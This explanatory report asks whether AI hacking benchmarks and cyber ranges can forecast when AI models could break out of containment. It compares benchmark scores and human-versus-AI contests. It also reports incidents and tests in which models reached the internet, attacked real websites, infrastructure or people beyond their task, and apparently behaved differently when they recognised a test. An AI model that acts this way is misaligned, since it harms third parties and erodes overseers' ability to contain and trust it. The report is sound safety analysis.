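# Can hacking benchmarks predict when AI models will break out of containment?

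## What would a forecast of AI escape have to predict?

Companies and government institutes that test artificial intelligence (AI) models now routinely measure how well the models can hack. Testers give the models puzzles, ask them to write attack code and have them try to break into simulated company networks. The models work as agents, which means that surrounding software gives them tools, such as a command line, and lets them pursue a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Scores have risen quickly, and several groups have fitted trend lines to them.

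The same agents run inside technical barriers that are meant to keep them from acting on the internet or on other people's computers. A model that hacks well enough could in principle get through those barriers, so one idea is to use the trend in benchmark scores to forecast how likely it is that a model will be able to break out by a given date. Whether the scores can support such a forecast depends first on what event is being forecast, and an escape has several parts.

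### Flaws, attacks and tests

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has more than a dozen definitions of the term. The broader ones cover weak procedures as well as faulty code. One of the narrower ones covers only "known" weaknesses, which would exclude undiscovered flaws, the ones that matter most here. An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability. Someone can find a vulnerability and still be unable to exploit it.

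A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when someone finds or uses it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix it. NIST's definition of *zero day attack* also covers hardware and firmware (the software built into devices).

Containment means the technical barriers that keep a model's actions inside an intended environment. Examples are a sandbox, which is an isolated computer (or part of one) where the model's commands run, and a rule that blocks internet traffic. A model escapes when it reaches systems outside these barriers, whether because of a flaw in them or a mistake in setting them up.

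Most hacking tests derive from the capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), a puzzle that security students and professionals have long used for practice. Suppose a teacher puts a slip of paper reading "purple teapot" in a box and locks it with a four-digit code, the year printed on a poster in the same room. A pupil notices the poster, tries the year, opens the box and reads out the words, which are the flag. The teacher doesn't have to watch, because only someone who opened the box would know the words. In the computer version, the box is a deliberately weak program or website, and the flag is a hidden string of text. Knowing that the teacher left a way in gives the pupil a large advantage over a real burglar. Test designers call a deliberate flaw like this "planted".

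A cyber range is a larger exercise in which an attacker must complete many linked steps in a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs a 32-step range that imitates a corporate network, which it describes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* NIST's glossary entry for *cyber range* likens the range to a sandbox, an apt comparison because testers must contain the model while it attacks.

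### Three ways out

A model can get out of containment through a setup error that leaves a path open. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, told the models in one set of capture-the-flag tests that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The target's invented name happened to match a real domain, and a model attacked the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. OpenAI (2026), which developed the model, noted that the attack involved no zero-day. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the website lacked several common protections and that most leading models found it easy to exploit, so the episode is weak evidence of how skilled any of them had become. The chance of this kind of escape depends mainly on how often people make mistakes, which no hacking score measures.

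A model may also escape through a known flaw if the operator has not installed the maker's patch. The model's skill matters more here than in the first case, but so does the operator's diligence, and a forecast would have to predict both.

A forecast would also have to account for flaws nobody knows about yet. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test reached the internet through a zero-day in software that the company ran inside its own test environment (OpenAI, 2026).

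The forecast concerns this last route. Careful operators can check their settings and install updates, but they cannot install a fix that nobody has written. They can add more barriers so that one flaw is not enough for a model to escape, but to decide how many, they need some idea of how readily a model finds such flaws.

A model can also do harm outside a test without escaping from it. In AISI's July 2026 cyber-range tests, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* does not class this as an escape, because the testers had deliberately left internet access open. A forecast of no escape from those tests would have been correct, but it would not have warned AISI of the security incident.

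### The parts of the event

For a model to escape through an unknown flaw, five things have to come together:

- the model is able to find the flaw;
- it is able to turn the flaw into a working exploit;
- it has the opportunity, which depends on what software the containment exposes and how long the model has to work on it;
- it is inclined to try;
- nobody stops it.

Other reports divide the problem in similar ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, names three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. It defines loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which is much graver than a single escape. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sorts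 its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and counts safeguards under opportunity. Separating safeguards from opportunity is more useful here, because a barrier and a person keeping watch fail in different ways.

For a single run inside a given containment, the parts combine as a product of probabilities:

P(escape) = P(tries) × P(finds a flaw, if it tries) × P(exploits it, if found) × P(nobody stops it, if it has an exploit)

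Opportunity is not a separate factor because it sets the values of the others. For example, a model is more likely to find a vulnerability if it has plenty of time and can reach a lot of software.

If a model tries to escape in one run in 1,000, succeeds in finding and exploiting a flaw half the time, and gets past the people and programs watching it one time in ten, the chance of escape is one in 20,000 per run. These figures are invented, but they show why a forecast has to state how many runs it covers: over 20,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one escape is about 63%. Irregular says its own incidents, which came from a setup error, occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and it typically runs thousands of simulations before a single model's release.

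In this example, perfect hacking skill would only double the risk, but inclination can change it much more. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured how readily a model attacked surrounding infrastructure during a hacking test. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the standing instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product, even though its underlying skill was the same.

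Hacking benchmarks can still be useful even if they measure only ability, because one factor near zero keeps the whole product near zero. As long as no model could find an unknown flaw in well-built software, nobody needed to estimate inclination or the quality of monitoring to rule out this kind of escape. A forecast of ability alone would therefore give the earliest date at which the other factors start to matter.

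After that date, ability is no longer a good guide. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. The product correlated at 0.84 with how often the models failed in simulated risk scenarios. Capability alone did not explain the differences, since GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite having a similar capability score. The 0.84 deserves some caution because the outcome had much the same structure as the score predicting it. Each scenario combined one motive, one capability and one form of evasion, and a model failed only if it both completed the harmful objective and got past the monitor. When models are compared scenario by scenario, the correlation drops to 0.57.

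A more capable model can even be less inclined to attack. OpenAI built a decoy test around very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack nearby infrastructure instead of solving the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and its more capable successor, Astra, in none. If behaviour in the decoy test carries over to real work, a forecast based on skill alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, so the results may not carry over.

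A model's opportunity to escape depends largely on factors outside the model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides these into the deployment context (the use and setting of the system), affordances (the resources within its reach) and permissions (what it has authority to do with them). Operators choose all three and can change them quickly. Monitoring might stop an attempt, but OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning were not running on the tests behind the July incident. Even where monitors do run, hacking tests are hard to monitor because a model doing exactly what its testers asked looks like an attacker, a problem Irregular compares to finding a needle in a "highly suspicious haystack".

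Benchmarks mostly leave out these later parts so that they can measure skill cleanly. Designers instruct the model to attack, which settles inclination unless the model refuses, and supply a target with a flaw in it, which settles opportunity. Usually nobody is defending the target. AISI's two ranges, for instance, are undefended networks in which the attacker already has a foothold. Even the benchmark closest to the subject, presented in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), uses only documented flaws, with no monitoring and no need for stealth. The paper points out that risk also depends on motive. Such benchmarks therefore test only the first two items on the list, finding and exploiting, and the flaw to be found is often certain to exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)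 likewise treats capability forecasts as one part of assessing loss-of-control risk, alongside the study of how often and why models use their capabilities.

### From a score to a date

Suppose, then, that the forecast is only about ability. Anyone who reads a date off a benchmark still relies on four premises:

1. The test measures the relevant skill.
2. The skill grows on a regular curve.
3. The target can be placed on that curve.
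4. The test conditions match the real ones.

If all four hold, the arithmetic is easy. If a score doubles every six months and the target is eight times today's level, the score will reach the target in three doublings, or eighteen months. If the target is actually 64 times today's level, it will take six doublings, or three years. The growth rate is the same in both cases, so the eighteen-month difference comes entirely from the guess about the target.

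AISI publishes one of the best-known curves, based on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes with a stated probability. AISI acknowledges limits at all four steps. Its tasks cover only some of the skills that real attacks need, and it calls the fitted curve "not a future prediction". It also says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how the skills would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

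Each premise can fail on its own. The first would be false if a model were excellent at finding planted flaws but mediocre at finding unknown ones. The second is hard to check once models score close to the maximum, because the test can no longer measure growth. The third may be the most difficult because, unlike with a puzzle, testers cannot time an expert on a flaw that nobody has found. They also do not know whether a given sandbox has such a flaw.

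Errors in the fourth premise run in both directions. AISI limits how much text a model may read and write in each attempt, so its results understate what the model could do with a higher limit. Testing on undefended targets overstates the model's ability. OpenAI takes the July incident as evidence that skills seen in tests apply in real settings. That seems right as proof that they can, but one incident cannot show which score corresponds to which real barrier. If the errors all ran in one direction, a forecast would still be useful because it would give the latest or the earliest plausible date. The following sections test each premise against the published results.

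### Who needs the answer

Safety thresholds already refer to zero-days. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to capability, is to produce working zero-day exploits of every severity, without human help, against a wide range of well-defended critical systems in real use. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) records that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, making it the first model to receive that designation, and released it two days later.

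Benchmarks alone did not settle that decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra also used two unknown ones. Experts then tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found more unknown flaws and wrote working exploits for them. The question of ability is therefore settled for this model, but it remains open for other developers' models and for stronger containment than anyone has yet tested.

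A forecast of when an escape was likely would have given OpenAI more time to prepare. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards, and after the July incident it paused some training for two weeks to harden its systems. Such work is easier to plan than to improvise. But a false alarm can delay research and lead to tests so restricted that they reveal less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that setting appropriate thresholds remains difficult, and a forecast with a wide range of dates does not make it much easier.

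People who build test environments face the same choice on a smaller scale, and more often. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers have it. AISI accepted the risk of giving earlier generations of models internet access, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It now wants testers to justify internet access each time, and to build containment that holds even if a model tests its boundaries.

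## What do the main hacking benchmarks measure, and how do models score on them?

Benchmark designers usually do part of the work that a model would have to do alone to break out through an unknown flaw. They may plant a flaw and check that someone can solve the puzzle, pick a real bug and give the model an input that triggers it, or build a network with an exploitable path through it. The less help they give, the more closely a score measures the skill that an escape would need. The tests below are ordered roughly from most help to least.

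### Puzzles with a known solution

The early benchmarks took their puzzles from hacking competitions for humans. InterCode-CTF has 100 puzzles from a competition for school students, NYU CTF Bench has 200, and Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles from four competitions. A model's score is the share of puzzles it solves.

These suites are now mostly of historical interest. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) note in *ExploitGym* that leading models already do well on many such benchmarks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes from its own tests that capture-the-flag exercises may be approaching saturation, where models score so high that a test no longer tells them apart.

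Developers also keep private test sets. On OpenAI's, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The news site Parameter reported the rise when OpenAI warned that its next models might be able to produce zero-day exploits. Another three months at that pace would have taken the score past 100%, so the set could not have shown a long trend. Some of the rise may also have come from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max being specialised for programming, rather than from three months of general progress.

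AISI wrote its own suite of tasks and sorted them by the experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice (one to three years in cybersecurity), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert (more than ten years). The tasks include web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The score is the average success rate over repeated attempts.

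Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task, according to AISI. A year later, AISI measured expert-level pass rates of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users. The version of the suite used for those measurements had 95 tasks, and the suite now has 96.

The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is too small to mean much. AISI also uses a 70-task version, which keeps old and new results comparable, and only eight of its tasks are at expert level. With five attempts at each expert task, one extra success adds 2.5 percentage points, which is nearly the whole gap. In its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI gave the model a score of 73%, higher than both later figures. But the rise from zero to about 70% in a year is far too large to be this kind of noise.

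The newest results on short tasks come from Irregular's Atomic Challenges suite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on network attacks, up from 94% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. Only the tasks on evading detection left room for improvement, with Astra scoring 52% and Sol 51%.

### Real bugs that someone has already found

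Puzzles are small and artificial, so several groups now test models on bugs from real software. In the easiest version of this test, the model only has to find an input that crashes the vulnerable program. This is mainly how models pass CyberGym, which has 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. OpenAI's figures, reported in Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, are 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version specialised for security work.

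To escape a sandbox, an attacker has to make the faulty program run instructions the attacker has chosen. Most of the difficulty is in getting from a crash to that point.

#### ExploitGym

ExploitGym tests the step after CyberGym's, in which a model must turn an input that triggers a bug into a working exploit. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome and other browsers) and 193 from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Wang and colleagues give the model the source code, a description of the bug and the triggering input, but withhold the patch, which would reveal the cause more directly. The model has two hours and a single attempt.

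To pass, a model must capture the flag by exploiting the assigned vulnerability. The flag sits where only unauthorised code could read it, but a model might reach it through some other, easier bug. A second AI model therefore reads the record of each run that captures the flag and judges whether the exploit used the assigned vulnerability. Human experts checked 58 of these verdicts. Of the two models used as judges, one agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

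With the standard defences off, Mythos Preview produced 157 valid exploits (17.5% of the set), GPT-5.5 produced 120 (13.4%) and GPT-5.4 produced 54. The other four models produced no more than 15 each. The testers had turned off the developers' safety filters through programmes for approved security researchers, so these figures reflect the models' ability rather than what an ordinary customer would get. OpenAI's default filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 when the testers turned them back on.

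The judge makes a large difference to how the two models compare, because it excludes flags captured through a bug other than the assigned one. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but 69 of Mythos Preview's flags and 90 of GPT-5.5's came through other bugs. Excluding those leaves 157 and 120. The exclusion makes sense for a controlled comparison, but less obviously for a forecast of escapes, because a model could also escape a sandbox through a bug the testers didn't have in mind.

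Wang and colleagues then switched on standard defences, such as loading a program at an unpredictable place in memory, and had the models retry the tasks they had solved.

| Model and defences | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, defences off | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| Mythos Preview, defences on | 25 | 17 | 3 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5, defences off | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
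| GPT-5.5, defences on | 10 | 3 | 8 | 21 |

With these defences on, Mythos Preview kept 45 of its 157 exploits (29%) and GPT-5.5 kept 18%. GPT-5.4 kept three of its 54, and the other models lost all of theirs. Real systems normally have these defences, so 45 is a better guide than 157 to what Mythos Preview could do in practice in two hours if it already knew the bug.

The kernel column is the most relevant to containment. Many sandboxes rely on the kernel to keep programs apart, and in these tasks the model's process has to get out of such a sandbox to reach the flag. GPT-5.5 did better here than Mythos Preview, both with and without defences, although it scored lower overall. Anyone forecasting from total scores would have picked the wrong model as the more likely to break out. However, the numbers are small, with eight successes for GPT-5.5 and three for Mythos Preview.

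Scores also depend on whether a model keeps trying. Claude Opus 4.7 produced seven exploits and the older Opus 4.6 produced 15, largely because Opus 4.7 often decided early that a bug was unexploitable and stopped. When the testers extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no further progress after the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours, so a short limit understates the gap between weak and strong models.

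Later scores come from developers. Neowin reports that GPT-5.5 scored 25.95% and GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5% in OpenAI's own runs. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) gives the newest score, 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced in November 2026. If OpenAI used the full set of 898 bugs, that would be about 436 exploits, nearly three times the best result in the paper.

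Wang and colleagues measured GPT-5.5 at 13.4%, about half the 26% that OpenAI measured for the same model. Anyone who compared the paper's 13.4% in May with OpenAI's 48.5% in November would count a change in the test set-up as progress. OpenAI's own figures still rise steeply, from 26% to 48.5%, and part of that rise comes from specialising models for security work.

#### ExploitBench

ExploitGym records only success or failure. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into 16 smaller achievements in five tiers to show where models get stuck. Its 41 bugs all come from V8, and all the defences that Google ships stay on. Checks built into the test software, not an AI judge, are used to determine whether the model has reached each achievement.

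Tier 5 is the lowest and tier 1 is the highest. The table shows the number of bugs on which each model reached a given tier in at least one of three attempts.

| Tier | What the model has to do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Run the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | Trigger the bug | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| 3 | Gain controlled access to memory inside V8's own sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
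| 2 | Gain access to memory outside that sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Redirect the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Run code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The step from tier 3 to tier 2 is the most relevant here because it requires escaping a real sandbox that runs on billions of devices. In May 2026, generally available models almost never did this. Mythos Preview did it on about half the bugs, and then usually gained full control. A pass/fail score would have given both GPT-5.5 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 a zero, even though GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 on 13 bugs and Haiku on none.

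The models had a lot of help at the start. The prompt contains a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, so reaching tier 5 is mostly a matter of reading the patch. After that, no human gives hints. In a separate set of runs, the test software sent automatic messages, which Lee and Brumley call nudges. A model got one if it went fifty turns without submitting anything, if it had used three quarters of its 300 turns, or if it stopped early. (A turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool.)

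The nudges did little to help the models produce full exploits. With them, Mythos Preview's count fell from 18 to 16. GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 on 22 bugs instead of 13 but still never ran its own code. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 bugs to eight at that tier, though connection failures cut short about three times as many of its runs. GPT-5.5 produced its only full exploit without nudges, when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. The news site The Decoder called the nudges human hints and reported that Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 bugs and GPT-5.5 on two, but the paper gives those counts for tier 2 without nudges.

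Costs varied even more than scores. An average attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 without nudges and $299 with them, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5 and under a dollar for Haiku. Three attempts without nudges at each of 41 bugs would cost about $25,000 for Mythos Preview, or about $1,400 for each bug it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a bug of this kind. Anyone with access to the model could therefore have afforded to run many attempts.

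Both benchmarks include bugs in V8. With defences on, Mythos Preview fully exploited 44% of those in ExploitBench but only 9% of those in ExploitGym. ExploitBench supplied the patch and counted the best of three attempts, while ExploitGym withheld the patch and allowed one attempt. ExploitGym's set also includes many crashes found by automated tools, some of which may not be exploitable. Each percentage depends on the benchmark's bugs and rules, so neither is the model's general success rate against V8. This makes it hard to forecast from them how the model would do against a new target.

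Newer models have beaten the results in the paper. A table from OpenAI, reproduced in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.5%, Mythos Preview at 74.2% and Mythos 5 at 78%. These percentages presumably include credit for partial progress, since 18 full exploits out of 41 would be 44%. Less than four months after Lee and Brumley published the test, Astra scored 100%.

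Both models scored much lower on OpenAI's own set of recently disclosed flaws, with Astra at 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra may have dropped from 100% to 39% because it had seen some of the older answers in training, or because the newer bugs are harder. Its score was 3.4 times Sol's on the new set but only about 1.4 times Sol's on the old one, so much of the difference between them didn't show there.

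### Simulated networks with a planted route

In a cyber range, the model has to work out for itself which bug to use. AISI's 32-step corporate range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over. AISI normally gives each model ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and records the average number of steps completed and the number of complete takeovers.

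Scoring the range by steps completed keeps it useful for longer than pass or fail scoring would, because it can show differences between models that don't finish. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (released in August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) completed 9.8, though neither came near the end.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. AISI reported that the first version it tested finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. A later version finished in six of ten, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's seven-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI points out that the improvement came without a new model release, so a trend line that gives each model one date and one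 score can miss such changes.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. These models can complete the range, but ten attempts are too few to show that the later Mythos Preview was twice as reliable as the earlier one.

When a model stalls on the range, it is also hard to tell whether the next step needs more hacking skill than the model has or the model has lost track of a long plan. AISI makes this caveat about GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, which kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. An escape through a single sandbox flaw might require great technical skill but little long-term planning. The range tests something closer to what a model could do after escaping.

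Irregular runs a similar test, CyScenarioBench, which consists of ten long attack scenarios. Irregular found that Astra solved nine of the ten at least once and had an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen gave Claude Mythos a score of 80, followed by Grok-4.5 with 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 46. Only Claude Mythos broke in during the harder of the firm's tests, which began without a stolen password. On ExploitBench, however, GPT-5.6 Sol was within five points of Mythos 5. The gap between two models evidently depends on whether a test measures skill at exploiting a given bug or at working through a network.

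AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest is Zero Energy, in which the designers planted no attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor solved it in every run they completed.

### Why a saturated test cannot support a trend

The longest task in the AISI suite used for time horizons takes a human expert 12 hours. A model that can reliably do 15-hour tasks and one that can reliably do 150-hour tasks would both score 100%. Forecasters need to know how far beyond 12 hours each model can go, and they can't learn that from these scores.

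Real models are close to this position. Six tasks in the suite take a human eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

Perfect scores make it hard to fit a curve to these data. Treating 100% as an ordinary score flattens the curve near the top, so progress appears to slow down when in fact the test has run out of hard tasks. Leaving out the newest models avoids this, but the curve then can't show whether progress has sped up since the older ones. A more careful method treats a perfect score as a lower bound on the model's ability. But several lower bounds in a row are compatible with both steady and very fast growth, so they give little support to the earliest plausible dates.

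Benchmarks become worse at distinguishing between models before scores reach 100%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber were less than four points apart on CyberGym, but more than 13 points apart on ExploitGym, where both scored under 40%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributes the early confusion over Mythos Preview to a similar problem. Many of the first benchmarks that people used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, so they barely showed its large advantage in writing exploits. Anthropic says that when it released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to capture the model's abilities.

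The usual remedy is a harder test, but that starts a new series of scores. Forecasters can join it to the old series only if several models have taken both tests and earned middling scores on each. A very hard test may not produce such scores. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building a test called Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it completely, while the next model, Astra, did so in every run it finished. These results show that the ability needed to solve the test lies between those of the two models, but they don't show how fast that ability is growing.

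ExploitGym has the opposite problem, because nobody knows what a perfect score would be. Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every bug, and some of the 898 may be impossible to exploit. Across all their experiments, at least one model succeeded on 239. GPT-6 Cyber's result suggests that the true maximum is well above that, but it could still be well below 898. If scores level off at, say, 60%, readers might conclude that models have stopped improving when they have in fact solved every solvable task. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports a 1.3% success rate on a subset that OpenAI picked from the "most difficult or impossible tasks" in ExploitGym. That could mean that Astra is weak on those bugs or that hardly any of them can be exploited.

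## How do models compare with human experts, in competitions and against the clock?

A score such as 18 bugs out of 41 can't be compared directly with a score on another target, but the time a human would need for each task can be, at least in principle. Security teams know roughly what a skilled attacker can do in an afternoon or a month, so they can judge the ability of a model that matches such an attacker more easily than that of one that scores 44%. Researchers compare models with people either by entering models in competitions against them or by timing people on a task and then giving a model the same task.

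### Palisade's two competitions

In March 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, opened two hacking competitions to AI agents. In the first, AI vs. Humans, agents and people had 48 hours to solve the same 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering. The agents worked without human help. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, explain that they set the difficulty so that an older Palisade agent, React&Plan, would solve about half the puzzles.

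The puzzles turned out to be too easy. React&Plan solved 14, and four of the seven agents solved 19. The best agent, CAI, came 20th among 403 registered teams, only 158 of which solved any puzzles.

A week later, three of the same agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, an annual contest with 8,129 human teams and 62 puzzles, which were more varied than those in the first event.

| Agent | AI vs. Humans: solved (of 20) | Rank | Cyber Apocalypse: solved (of 62) | Rank |
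|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade's Claude Code agent | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| React&Plan | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |

CAI and the Claude Code agent performed almost equally well in the first contest but very differently in the second. About two thirds of the Cyber Apocalypse puzzles required agents to communicate with other machines, which Palisade had not built its agents to do. The gap therefore reflects the software around the model at least as much as the model's skill.

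CAI's result in the first contest also shows that an agent can be fast without solving every puzzle. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that CAI had solved 19 puzzles and stood sixth overall when its developers paused it after three hours. It finished 20th. Since ties went to the faster team, the teams that overtook it had presumably solved the one puzzle it missed. No other AI agent finished ahead of CAI, so all of those teams were human.

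Petrov and Volkov used the Cyber Apocalypse results to estimate the agents' time horizon, and found that they had an even chance of solving puzzles that took the median participant about an hour.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Palisade's contests used puzzles, whereas DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, used real software in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' automated systems had to find and repair flaws in open-source programs. Organisers had planted most of the flaws, modelling them on old ones but writing them afresh so that language models could not have seen the answers. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

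Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Some older accounts give 77% and 61% because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% and patched 25%. The final used different programs and gave teams more freedom in how they ran their systems, so the rise can't be attributed to better systems alone.

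Every team's system also found at least one flaw that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 such flaws at the time. In *SoK*, an analysis of the competition's records, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) counted 25 in ten software projects and found that the systems had patched 12 of the flaws.

These are real discoveries, but the task was easier than an escape. To get credit for a flaw, a system only had to supply an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing, and didn't have to write an exploit. Organisers also provided test harnesses, small programs that feed input to a chosen part of the software, so the systems knew where to start.

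Language models were not responsible for all of the successes either. Zhang and colleagues tried to find the same flaws with an ordinary fuzzer, a much older kind of tool that feeds a program many varied inputs and watches for crashes. In runs of up to six hours, it found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs tend to need more structure. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Zhang and colleagues credit most of these to language models, which could read the code and work out what kind of input would reach the flaw.

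The final ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, scored 219.4, and its system stopped working after the third of seven phases. The third-placed system stopped after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied just the basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

DARPA also gave an average cost of about $152 per task. Slides from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* define this as the cost of any one success, which could be a crashing input, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a correctly assembled set of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each comes to nearly 2,400 successes. DARPA reported only 72 different flaws, so the count must include the same flaws many times over. Dividing the total by 72 gives about $5,000 per flaw, including the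 patches, which is still cheap but 33 times the average per task.

No human team attempted the same tasks, so the competition cannot rank the systems against people.

### Live contests in 2026

By the 2025–26 season, people were using models openly in ordinary competitions. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid et al., 2026) describes that season from the point of view of players and organisers. In the qualifying round of DiceCTF, a prominent international contest, models solved all but one of the puzzles in binary exploitation, which involves attacking compiled programs. The exception was a Linux kernel problem, which was the hardest in the category and the most like a sandbox escape. Models did write kernel exploits in ExploitGym, but there the testers had supplied the bug.

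At another contest, Insomni'hack, the winning team used AI to solve 27 of 30 puzzles. One of the other three involved about eight gigabytes of data, which the team's tools could not take in. The second required playing a video game on a physical console, and the third required talking the organisers into something in person, so we can learn little from these two about the limits of a model's hacking skill.

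Macaulay and colleagues built an agent that solved twenty of the puzzles in a beginners' contest in under ten minutes. The organisers had told them that the contest needed no AI policy because models weren't much help.

Two results from the summer look less impressive. An "AI hacker" came 18th in the general division of the Codegate final in Seoul in July (유, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, 2026). In August, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) described Hack The Box data in which teams with AI solved puzzles faster, but the top human team solved more of them. CAI's result in March 2025 showed the same pattern.

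Both results came before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so neither is a good guide to the best models of December 2026. Contest results also depend on who enters. An agent built by a finalist may be much weaker than one an AI developer could enter, and human finalists are among the best in the world.

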